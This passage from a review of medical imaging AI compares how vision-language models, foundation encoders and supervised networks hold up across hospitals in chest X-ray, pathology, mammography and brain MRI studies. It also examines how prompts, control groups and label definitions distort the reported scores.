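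The patients differ too. Fluid around the lungs appears in 2.9% of the Spanish X-rays and 57% of the Aachen ones, which staff took at the bedside. Specificity doesn't depend directly on how common a finding is, but bedside patients without fluid may well have pneumonia or heart failure, which makes them harder to distinguish from patients with fluid than healthy outpatients would be.

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured how much the choice of controls affects tuberculosis detection. They tested three medical vision-language models (BioMedCLIP, CheXficient and MedSigLIP) and a general one, OpenCLIP. Using the TBX11K dataset, they compared the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays first with 800 from healthy people and then with 800 from people with other illnesses. AUROC was lower with the sick controls than with the healthy ones, by 0.14 for CheXficient, 0.26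 for BioMedCLIP and 0.31 for MedSigLIP. The hospital and the share of positives stayed the same.

On Vietnamese X-rays, the medical models were even worse at telling tuberculosis from other specific diseases. MedSigLIP had an AUROC of 0.918 for telling tuberculosis from X-rays with no finding, but 0.331 for telling it from pneumonia. It usually gave a pneumonia patient a higher tuberculosis score than it gave a tuberculosis patient. CheXficient fell from 0.945 to 0.466, even though its developers had pretrained it partly on data from this Vietnamese collection. The scores may partly reflect how abnormal an X-ray looks, although Akhtar and colleagues didn't test which image features produced them.

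The losses in Xu and colleagues' hospital archives could therefore come partly from sicker controls. The first version of their benchmark supports this caution, because models scored higher on its hospital data than on its public data. It had only three private datasets, all Chinese, and four findings. Mean AUROC was 0.88 on 11 public findings and 0.95 on the Chinese data for MAVL, 0.78 and 0.91 for ResNet, and 0.81 and 0.84 for DenseNet. Changing the hospitals and findings turned this apparent gain into a loss.

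The models did worse on children than on new adult patients. In the first version, the eight models' mean AUROC for pneumonia was 0.81 in adults from Nanjing and 0.57 in children. MAVL fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and CheXzero from 0.79 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on adults. A model can thus perform well in a new country and still fail on patients of a kind missing from its pretraining data.

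### A supervised rival that collapsed

The tuberculosis study also contains the most striking recent result in favour of foundation models. Akhtar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on TBX11K, starting from ImageNet weights. They tested it and the vision-language models on X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States and from Shenzhen in China. The vision-language models had not been trained on labelled cases from any of the three datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

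| Model | TBX11K, all controls | TBX11K, healthy controls | Montgomery | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 0.999 | – | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| CheXficient | 0.795 | 0.865 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.800 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.907 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.742 | 0.872 | 0.890 | 0.813 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.564 | 0.602 | 0.610 | 0.623 |

The supervised network was almost perfect on its own dataset, TBX11K, but poor on Montgomery and Shenzhen, where the three medical models beat it by 18 to 35 points. At least part of the medical models' apparent improvement at these new sites seems to come from the controls, who are all healthy. The models also scored higher on TBX11K when only its healthy controls were used. With healthy controls in all three datasets, the scores of MedSigLIP and BioMedCLIP changed by no more than 6 points in either direction at the new sites.

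This is an advantage for a clinic with no labelled cases. OpenCLIP, which was pretrained on a large collection of general captioned images, did no better than the supervised network, so the advantage depends on medical pretraining.

It is less clear whether the result shows that pretraining makes a classifier robust. An AUROC of 0.999 is suspiciously high for tuberculosis, which resembles other lung diseases, and the network may have learned something peculiar to TBX11K. The vision-language models had no TBX11K labels to learn such a cue from, so they differed from the network in more than pretraining. A fairer test would train a classifier on a medical encoder's features with the same labels. If that classifier's AUROC also fell to 0.63, the vision-language models' robustness would have come from avoiding the labels and not from the pretrained features.

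The supervised baseline was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.5 AUROC points in Shenzhen over five training runs. After Akhtar and colleagues removed possible duplicates across datasets and retrained the combined network, its AUROC reached 0.733 in Shenzhen and 0.678 in Montgomery, although two of the five runs got worse at each site. They note that their procedure doesn't establish how good a supervised tuberculosis classifier could be. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, supervised networks trained on data from several hospitals came much closer to the best vision-language models.

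Unlike Xu and colleagues, Akhtar and colleagues also carried thresholds from one dataset to another. They chose each model's threshold to reach 95% sensitivity on TBX11K's training images, then applied it to four test sets. Only four of the 16 combinations of model and test set kept a sensitivity of 95%. Two of those four were OpenCLIP, which also flagged about 96% of the people without tuberculosis. The medical models' sensitivity ranged from 85% to 98%, so it fell much less than Chapagai and colleagues saw when they moved a supervised network's thresholds to Stanford. But on the Vietnamese X-rays, CheXficient detected 98% of tuberculosis cases while also flagging 209 of 210 pneumonia patients as having tuberculosis.

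A model's scores can also be stable across hospitals for reasons other than pretraining. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared two frozen encoders, Google's CXR-Foundation and Microsoft's MedImageInsight. MedImageInsight was slightly more accurate on most tasks, while CXR-Foundation's results were steady across the Boston and NIH data. The study did not test a conventional network, which might have been just as steady.

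### How the wording of a prompt changes the score

Different descriptions of the same disease can give very different zero-shot results. The reason lies in how these models calculate a score. Let v be the features of an image, q₁ the features of a text such as "pulmonary tuberculosis is present" and q₀ those of the opposite text. With a positive scaling factor α, the score Akhtar and colleagues used is

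s = exp(α v·q₁) / [exp(α v·q₀) + exp(α v·q₁)].

This rises whenever v·(q₁ − q₀) rises, so the model's ranking of patients depends only on that quantity. It is a weighted sum of the image features, like the score from a linear probe, but the weights come from two pieces of text instead of labelled cases. Rewording either text changes the weights and therefore the classifier.

Akhtar and colleagues tested five sets of prompts on the same images. AUROC changed significantly in 21 of 48 comparisons with their main set. CheXficient's AUROC on TBX11K was 0.835 with prompts worded like a radiology report and 0.622 with prompts stating that tuberculosis was "present" or "absent". This 21-point gap is larger than many of the losses that researchers attribute to a new hospital.

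No single prompt wording worked best at every site. With report-style prompts, BioMedCLIP improved slightly in Montgomery, from 0.890 to 0.903, but fell from 0.813 to 0.728 in Shenzhen. A hospital therefore needs some labelled cases to check whether the best prompt at another site suits its own images. This weakens the main attraction of zero-shot classification, which is that it can be used without labelled cases.

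MedKLIP's strong results in the benchmark also depend on how users word their prompts. Wang, Liu and Arcucci (2024), in *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?*, used GPT-4o to write prompts in six styles, from a bare disease name to a radiologist's description. They tested MedKLIP, KAD (a related model) and BioViL, the predecessor of BioViL-T. Unfamiliar styles lowered AUROC by about 10% on average, even for diseases included in the models' pretraining. MedKLIP lost 18% with plain-English descriptions, enough to lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.65, although these descriptions were the closest to its original prompts. BioViL's AUROC hardly changed, but it averaged only 0.588, already close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

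MedKLIP and MAVL may rank above CheXzero and BioViL-T partly because they use better text, rather than because they recognise images better. They are designed to use detailed descriptions of each disease, whereas CheXzero and BioViL-T compare the image with shorter prompts. *XBench* (2025) found that MedKLIP and MAVL also recognised COVID-19, which is absent from their pretraining data, better than two models that did better on familiar diseases, and it attributes this to detailed prompts. Luo and colleagues found that training and testing their model with enriched descriptions raised its AUROC from 0.769 to 0.795 on the NIH data and from 0.871 to 0.905 on the Stanford data.

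One possible remedy is to combine several prompts, but the evidence is mixed. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) used MedImageInsight to detect pneumonia in adults and children. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with the true labels and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It differed by up to 46% between prompts. Ensembles that combined text and image features improved the results. With few labelled cases, these ensembles performed up to 43% better in adults than fine-tuning or a linear probe. However, when Akhtar and colleagues averaged the scores from their five prompt sets, AUROC rose in only five of 12 cases. The two results may be compatible, because the Matthews coefficient, like the F1 score, can rise without the model ranking patients any better.

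### How the definition of a label changes the score

The reference labels can affect a model's score as much as the prompt does. In Luo and colleagues' table, CheXzero's AUROC was 0.879 on the Stanford data and 0.670 on the NIH data, though it was trained on neither. The Stanford test has cleaner labels, as in Chapagai and colleagues' comparison, and usually covers five common findings, while the NIH test covers 14. The 21-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone.

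Label errors lower specificity at 95% sensitivity especially sharply. Suppose a detector scores every diseased patient above every healthy one, but 10% of the X-rays a hospital labels as diseased are really healthy. To reach 95% measured sensitivity, the detector would have to flag half of those mislabelled X-rays. Since they look like any other healthy X-ray, it would also flag half of all healthy patients. Its specificity would fall from 1 to 0.5, while its AUROC would fall only from 1 to 0.95.

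Differences in labelling may have contributed to the performance losses in Xu and colleagues' hospital archives. Five radiologists agreed on the labels for the Vietnamese public test set, but most of the archive images come from Jinling Hospital and Aachen, which took their labels from routine reports, in Aachen's case by a single reader. Xu and colleagues also had to translate each hospital's categories into a common list. They counted Aachen's "pulmonary congestion" as oedema and reduced its five severity grades to present or absent, leaving out one as equivocal. A model trained on another hospital's definition of oedema could lose specificity on the Aachen images without being any worse at reading them.

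Testing a model against two sets of labels isn't enough to isolate this effect, because one set may also mark more patients as diseased. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) removes changes due only to the share of positive labels when it compares supervised networks and vision-language models. A similar check on the hospital archives could show how much of MedKLIP's smaller loss depends on whose definition of each finding the benchmark uses.

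## General-purpose vision-language models on images from new hospitals

General-purpose vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, are trained on many kinds of text and images, much of it from the web. A user can give one an X-ray and ask in plain words whether it shows pneumonia.

There is a reasonable case that these models should work equally well at every hospital. Zech and colleagues' network did badly in Indiana apparently because it had learned which of its two training hospitals had more pneumonia. A web-scale model has less opportunity to learn such a shortcut, because no single hospital dominates its training data and nobody has fitted its answers to one hospital's labels. But equal accuracy across hospitals can also mean that a model is mediocre at all of them.

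A good test would run a general model and a specialist classifier on the same unpublished images from several hospitals, but no known study has done this. The nearest evidence comes mostly from public datasets. It favours general models on tissue slides, but on chest X-rays, general models with steady scores often have low accuracy or give answers that hardly depend on the image.

### Uniform without being robust

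In Akhtar and colleagues' tuberculosis study, when the controls were healthy, the general-purpose model OpenCLIP had no drop in AUROC at the new sites, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 at every site. The supervised ResNet-50's AUROC dropped far more but was still slightly higher than OpenCLIP's at both new sites.

The extreme case is a model that ignores the image, because no change of scanner can affect its answers. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, looked for this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR family. They kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A model that reads the image should change its answer mainly when the label changes. As a specialist reference, they used linear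 probes on RAD-DINO's features.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Correct answers changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO probes | 66.0% | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 63.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 61.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | 57.4% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48.9% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med, 7B | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

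Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The column covers the 1,976 questions that need the image, but the RAD-DINO probes could answer only 1,400 of them. LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed.

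On 1,380 further questions about Stanford X-rays, each system behaved much as it had on the Boston X-rays. LLaVA-Med was consistent only because it ignored the images from both hospitals. RAD-DINO had an advantage over the general models in Boston because its pretraining images included MIMIC-CXR. In a separate test on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

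### MedGemma outside its training data

MedGemma is Google's open medical version of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, its developers Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) list MIMIC-CXR among its training sources and say that CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 were not used at any stage of development. MedGemma is therefore one of the few models of this kind with something like both an internal and an external test. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over findings and multiplied by 100. All the models answered without task-specific training.

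| Model | MIMIC-CXR, set A | MIMIC-CXR, set B | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9 | 40.5 | 48.1 | 50.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 90.0 | 40.2 | 49.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.2 | 26.7 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.0 | 32.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 31.9 | 37.0 | 39.2 |

Radiologists had checked the labels for the 1,532 examples in set A, but not for the 2,461 in set B. CheXpert has 668 examples and ChestX-ray14 has 1,962. The first three columns cover the same five findings, and the last covers three others.

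MedGemma clearly did better than Gemma 3 at both new hospitals. Whether it was more robust depends on which Boston test set, A or B, counts as internal. MedGemma 4B scored 41 points lower at Stanford than on set A, but 8 points higher than on set B. Both sets come from the same hospital, so a change of site can't explain the 48-point difference between them.

Estimates of effective robustness are just as unstable. With set B, a line fitted on the logit scale to the four models without MedGemma's medical training predicts a CheXpert score of about 49 for both MedGemma models. They scored 48.1 and 49.9, so by this estimate they have essentially no effective robustness. With set A, the predictions are about 43 and 44, which would give each model five or six points. Four baselines are too few to settle whether the MedGemma models have effective robustness, and both estimates extrapolate beyond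 the baselines' range. MedGemma was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, and Shi and colleagues showed for photographs that this kind of training can make a model look less robust than it is.

An independent study suggests that the prompt matters as much as the hospital the images come from. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma 4B, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med on six findings, using 3,066 imaging studies from MIMIC-CXR, 3,851 from OpenI (a collection of American outpatient X-rays) and 4,998 from PadChest. Software extracted the reference labels from radiology reports, and a single reader agreed with them only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50).

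When the prompt asked about all six findings together, MedGemma never reported one as present in 21,862 judgments on the Spanish images. Each finding occurred in at most 9.3% of the evaluated patients there, so MedGemma was still right at least 90% of the time. In Boston, where the findings were far more common among the labelled cases, its accuracy was about 37 percentage points lower. Accuracy alone would therefore make MedGemma look better in Spain, where it missed every case, than at the Boston hospital that supplied some of its training data.

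LLaVA-Med also reported no findings at any site. Its accuracy on each finding therefore equaled the share of images without that finding, which was over 90% in both OpenI and PadChest. When Yu and colleagues asked about one finding at a time, LLaVA-Med instead reported every finding as present, and MedGemma, which had reported no findings on the Spanish dataset PadChest, began to report some.

For five of the six findings, CheXagent, the chest X-ray specialist, also missed every Spanish case. But the scores behind its yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.692, so it could still rank patients to some extent. MedGemma has no comparable figure. Label differences probably don't explain all of this variation between sites. Only six of the 17 significant differences in false-positive rate between pairs of sites were shared by MedGemma and CheXagent, although both were tested on the same images and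 labels.

F1 scores for written reports can also be falsely reassuring. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, MedGemma's reports had an F1 score of 0.47 on Indiana X-rays and 0.43 on Boston X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. However, 66% of its Indiana reports were duplicates of one another, compared with 14% of its Boston reports. Some repetition is reasonable for healthy outpatients, but the F1 scores alone don't show this difference in MedGemma's behavior.

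### A paired comparison on tissue slides

The best evidence for general models comes from pathology. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) gave each model a reference patch of tissue and two candidates, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. The correct candidate showed the same type of tissue as the reference, and guessing would score 0.5. In the within-hospital test, all three patches came from one hospital. In the cross-hospital test, the wrong candidate came from the same hospital as the reference and the correct one came from another, so a model that matches patches by staining or scanner instead of tissue type will choose wrongly.

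| Model | CAMELYON16, within → across | TCGA, within → across | BEETLE, within → across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 (pathology) | 0.853 → 0.625 | 0.683 → 0.440 | 0.905 → 0.565 |
| Midnight (pathology) | 0.828 → 0.640 | 0.690 → 0.357 | 0.910 → 0.477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.815 → 0.730 | 0.697 → 0.558 | 0.838 → 0.579 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.797 → 0.681 | 0.702 → 0.589 | 0.863 → 0.571 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.688 → 0.590 | 0.595 → 0.515 | 0.748 → 0.570 |
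| Qwen3.5's image encoder alone | 0.675 → 0.555 | 0.632 → 0.410 | 0.795 → 0.329 |

CAMELYON16 covers two hospitals, TCGA three sources and BEETLE four. The cross-hospital tests had 400, 600 and 1,200 comparisons respectively.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Midnight had nearly the same within-hospital accuracy on CAMELYON16 and TCGA, but across hospitals Gemini was 9 points better on CAMELYON16 and 20 points better on TCGA. This is effective robustness, and low within-hospital accuracy can't explain it. On BEETLE, Gemini's cross-hospital lead over Virchow2 was only 1.4 points.

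GPT-5 Nano had the smallest drop in the table on TCGA, 8 points, but its cross-hospital score of 0.515 was barely better than guessing. On CAMELYON16, its drop was less than half of Virchow2's, but it still ended with a lower score.

The comparison somewhat favored the general models. Zhang and colleagues prompted them to focus on cells and tissue structure and to ignore differences in staining. Without that instruction, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.705 to 0.668 on CAMELYON16, less than 3 points ahead of Midnight. The pathology encoders had no equivalent instruction. The study measured the raw distance between the encoders' features, but a classifier trained on those features could learn to give less weight to the ones that reflect staining. The task also differs substantially from diagnosis.

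The results don't fit neatly with the idea that training on web-scale data protects a model from site signatures. Qwen3.5's image encoder comes from a family trained on roughly 5 billion web images, yet by itself it chose the same-hospital patch more often than not on both TCGA and BEETLE. Zhang and colleagues tested the encoders of three general models this way, and the full models beat their own encoders in eight of nine cross-hospital tests. The image features evidently carry information about the hospital. The full models may do better because they can follow an instruction about which differences matter, rather than because their training images came from many sources.

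### Why effective robustness is hard to compute

Effective robustness can't be calculated without an internal score, and commercial general models have none. Their developers don't publish a list of training images, so outsiders can't set aside test cases from the same source. Without that list, outsiders also can't confirm that a public dataset is external, because the model may have been trained on it. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether general-purpose benchmarks are new to MedGemma, given how much data went into its base model. Akhtar and colleagues found no record that MedSigLIP, the image encoder inside MedGemma, was trained on their tuberculosis datasets, but they point out that it still could have been.

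Unpublished images would reduce this problem, but the studies that may have used them provide little evidence about differences between hospitals. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes a CT dataset and an MRI dataset identified only by number. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 61.0% of the CT questions and 55.5% of the MRI questions correctly, compared with 61.1% and 64.7% for MedGemma 1.5, but the report does not give results by hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* tested a proprietary model on eye lesions from a single centre. The model was correct in 70.0% of cases using the images alone.

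According to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), a system built on NeuroVFM, a model trained on a hospital's own scans, beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at writing reports and sorting urgent cases. NeuroVFM still needs broader testing in other health systems, where its lead may shrink.

Another difficulty is that a model that answers only "present" or "absent" gives a single sensitivity and specificity, not the ranking of patients needed to calculate AUROC. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. They treated "present" with confidence c as a c/100 probability that the finding was present, and "absent" as 1 − c/100. For each of three findings, they showed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini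 2.5 Pro the same 1,500 Stanford X-rays, half of which software had labelled positive.

GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC for lung oedema, at 0.836, but flagged only 4.3% of the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.745 and flagged 97.3% of the cases, but also flagged about three-quarters of the patients without oedema. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet failed on oedema at Stanford in much the same way as GPT-5.4, but its threshold came from another hospital, while GPT-5.4 had no hospital-specific threshold. A general model's threshold can therefore be badly placed even if it wasn't set at another hospital. Haupt and colleagues used images from only one source, so they couldn't measure whether GPT-5.4's sensitivity varies between hospitals.

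Commercial models change faster than researchers can test them, and none of the cross-hospital results above covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), both models did well at judging whether two medical images were correctly aligned, including when the images appeared only as contours, which had been difficult for earlier models. This is an improvement in handling medical images, but the task didn't test diagnosis. Examples from one dataset also made Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash perform worse on some images from another, so general models can be sensitive to a change of dataset too.

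Other recent versions have done poorly on hard clinical cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 unusual cases from real patients. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed seven. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the pass rates don't predict accuracy on routine scans. Open models are easier to study over time. Yu and colleagues recorded the exact revision of MedGemma they used, so another hospital can run the same weights on its own images even after Google releases a newer version.

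## Benchmarks in mammography and MRI

Recent benchmarks in mammography and MRI compare many pretrained models using a single procedure. The mammography benchmark includes no conventional supervised network. Two studies of MRI and other three-dimensional scans include networks without pretraining. The best pretrained models outperformed these networks at new hospitals, but weak baselines and the pretrained models' higher overall accuracy may explain much of the lead.

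### Fifteen encoders on mammograms

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pretrained encoders on three tasks. These were grading breast density (the share of dense tissue) in four categories, predicting the BI-RADS category, and detecting cancer. Radiologists use BI-RADS categories to record how suspicious a mammogram looks, from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer).

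For each task, the researchers froze every encoder, trained a linear probe on one source dataset and applied the probe unchanged to datasets from elsewhere. Of the 15 public datasets, 12 were used only for external testing. The correlation in the table compares the encoders' ranking on internal data with their ranking on external data, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Task | Source dataset | External datasets | Rank correlation | Average change in AUROC |
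|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS | VinDr-Mammo, Vietnam | 5 | 0.89 | −0.092 |
| Density | EMBED, United States | 8 | 0.76 | −0.092 |
| Cancer | RSNA, Australian site | 11 | 0.61 | +0.017 |

The encoders' BI-RADS ranking hardly changed on data from outside Vietnam. Mammo-FM and MaMA, two mammography models trained with text, ranked near the top on both internal and external data, so their external lead seems to reflect higher accuracy overall rather than effective robustness. The rank correlation isn't enough to confirm this because it ignores the size of the performance differences between encoders.

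The average encoder lost 0.092 on both tasks, but this was a larger share of its advantage over guessing on BI-RADS than on density. Its BI-RADS score fell from about 0.70 to 0.61, which erased nearly half of that advantage. Its density score fell from about 0.93 to 0.84, which left most of the advantage intact.

The small gain on cancer doesn't mean that the encoders work better abroad, because some of the datasets may be easier to classify. Only 4% of the Australian exams show cancer, compared with 74% in CMMD, a Chinese dataset. Prevalence alone doesn't change AUROC, but a dataset with so many cancers may contain more obvious tumours than a screening programme finds. For the Vietnamese exams, Nguyen and colleagues derived the cancer labels from BI-RADS, counting categories 1 and 2 as healthy and category 5 as cancer, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between.

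The internal cancer test also contained only 44 exams with cancer. With so few, an AUROC of about 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so chance may have lowered the correlation between internal and external rankings.

### Text, photographs and mammograms

The next table gives the average external AUROC of 12 of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
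|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms and reports from EMBED and two private collections | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | EMBED mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms with text, from VinDr-Mammo and a private collection | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.638 |
| GLAM | EMBED mammograms with text | 0.581 | 0.857 | 0.610 |
| DINOv3 | Everyday photographs | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
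| DINOv3-EMBED | As DINOv3, then EMBED mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday photographs | 0.614 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
| DINOv2-EMBED | As DINOv2, then EMBED mammograms | 0.612 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.604 | 0.853 | 0.659 |
| RayDINO | Chest X-rays | 0.609 | 0.842 | 0.597 |
| RAD-DINO | As DINOv2, then chest X-rays | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| VersaMammo | Mammograms from three datasets | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |

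DINOv3, which had no medical pretraining, came third of the 15 encoders on both BI-RADS and cancer, behind MaMA and Mammo-FM. MaMA's lead over DINOv3 on BI-RADS was within the margin of error. The encoders differed less on density, where most scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

Encoders trained with text averaged higher than image-only encoders on all three tasks, by 5 points on cancer, 3 on BI-RADS and 1.5 on density, but the two groups also differed in other ways. MaMA's developers generated its text from a table of patient data that included density and BI-RADS, so its pretraining came close to supervised training on two of the three tasks. GLAM was also trained on EMBED images with text, and it did worse than DINOv3 on BI-RADS and cancer.

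Mammo-FM was trained on real clinical reports, but also on two private collections that MaMA's developers didn't use, so more varied images could explain some of its success. EMBED is also one of the external test sets for BI-RADS and cancer, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that encoders pretrained on it may have gained a small advantage there.

Results also varied widely between datasets. Mammo-FM led MaMA by an average of 4 points on BI-RADS, but the two performed similarly on three of the five external datasets. The lead came from the other two, an Egyptian set of contrast-enhanced mammograms and an American set of scanned films. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that Mammo-FM is more robust to changes in how the image was made. The choice between the two models may matter little for a hospital that uses ordinary digital mammography.

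The published margins of error, about 1.6 points on these averages, come from resampling cases within each dataset, so they don't measure how much the averages would change with a different set of five datasets.

VersaMammo scored low in the independent benchmark, where MaMA beat it on all three tasks. In contrast, its developers' paper, *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), reports that VersaMammo ranked first in 20 of 24 external experiments, with MaMA second overall. The results may differ partly because Nguyen and colleagues tested only the encoder from VersaMammo's first stage of pretraining, whereas the developers' final model went through a second stage. The benchmark results therefore don't refute the developers' claim, but they show that pretraining on mammograms from several sources wasn't enough by itself.

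### When more mammograms made an encoder worse

Nguyen and colleagues made DINOv3-EMBED by continuing DINOv3's pretraining on EMBED. The two encoders differ only in this extra training, so comparing them comes close to isolating its effect. With it, external AUROC fell from 0.635 to 0.601 on BI-RADS and from 0.677 to 0.626 on cancer, and rose only from 0.848 to 0.853 on density.

Training on EMBED should, if anything, have helped DINOv3-EMBED on the BI-RADS and cancer tasks, because the external test sets for both included EMBED. Training on a single collection may have replaced some of the general features that DINOv3 had learned from photographs. Badly chosen training settings could have the same effect.

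By contrast, further training DINOv2 on EMBED left its BI-RADS and cancer scores almost unchanged and lowered its density score by 2 points. RAD-DINO, which is DINOv2 further trained on chest X-rays, scored 5 points lower than DINOv2 on cancer, so specialising in one kind of medical image evidently doesn't guarantee better features for another.

These external scores alone don't show that DINOv3-EMBED is less robust than DINOv3, because it may also be less accurate on the source data. For BI-RADS this seems likely, since the internal and external rankings agreed closely.

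Nguyen and colleagues used UMAP to plot the features that five encoders extracted from EMBED and VinDr-Mammo images. UMAP places images with similar features close together on a flat map. The two datasets remained visibly separate for every encoder, including MaMA and Mammo-FM. An encoder can therefore do relatively well on external data and still encode where an image came from, as pathology encoders do.

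Differences between the patients may explain part of the separation. In VinDr-Mammo, 90% of the images with density labels fall in the two densest categories, compared with 45% in EMBED. An encoder that recorded only breast density would still separate many Vietnamese images from American ones. The maps therefore don't show how much of the separation is due to scanners and processing.

### The missing supervised network

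The mammography benchmark can rank kinds of pretraining, but it can't show whether large-scale pretraining is better than the usual approach. It lacks a conventional network trained on the same Vietnamese, American or Australian labels and tested on the same external images. The encoders lost 0.092 in AUROC on those images. Nguyen and colleagues' results are compatible with a conventional network losing 0.15 from the same internal score, which would make pretraining look useful, or 0.05, which would make it look harmful.

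Linear probes also understate what the encoders could do after full fine-tuning, as the researchers acknowledge. The best external AUROC for cancer was only 0.718. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025) reports 0.937 for a supervised detector on 761 images from Thai hospitals outside the network that supplied its development data. The images and labels differ, so this doesn't prove that the detector is better. But the benchmark leaves out specialised detectors, which are the alternatives a hospital would consider.

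### Brain scans from India, Boston and Denmark

FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI models, included supervised baselines. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 19 pretrained models from 16 teams. Teams in the Method Track could pretrain only on FOMO60K, a collection of 60,529 scans from 11,187 people, while those in the Open Track could use any data.

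Each team then adapted its model to three tasks with very few labelled cases: detecting an infarct (brain tissue killed by a blocked artery), outlining a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining) and estimating the patient's age. The training cases came from India and Boston, and the test cases from routine care at several Danish hospitals.

The organisers trained one set of supervised baselines on the same Indian and Boston cases as the teams, and another on Danish cases from the competition's validation set. The table compares both with the best Method Track model for each task. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1.

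| Task and measure | Training cases | Danish test cases | Supervised, same training cases | Supervised, Danish cases | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct, AUROC | 21 (India) | 320 | 0.579 | 0.684 | 0.789 |
| Meningioma, Dice | 23 (India) | 107 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Age, average error in years | 200 (Boston) | 800 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

Overall, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above the supervised baseline trained on the same cases. Two ranked above the baseline trained on Danish cases, though only FOMO2JOMO, the Method Track winner, did so by a significant margin. Munk and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned foundation model can overcome the shift between continents with only a few labelled cases.

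This is unusually direct evidence that pretraining helps at a new hospital when labels are scarce, but the supervised baselines were weak. The Boston patients had a mean age of 62, while the Danish test patients had a mean age of 49 and a standard deviation of 17 years. If the Danish ages roughly follow a normal distribution, guessing 62 for everyone would give an average error of about 17 years, and guessing 49 would give about 14. The supervised networks did little better, with errors of 16.8 and 13.1 years.

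The baseline trained on Danish cases was also no substitute for a well-developed local model. It had 80 training cases for infarcts, but for meningiomas and age it had only 25 and 200, about as many as the teams had from abroad. Even the best pretrained model had a Dice score of only 0.26, which means its outlines matched the true ones poorly.

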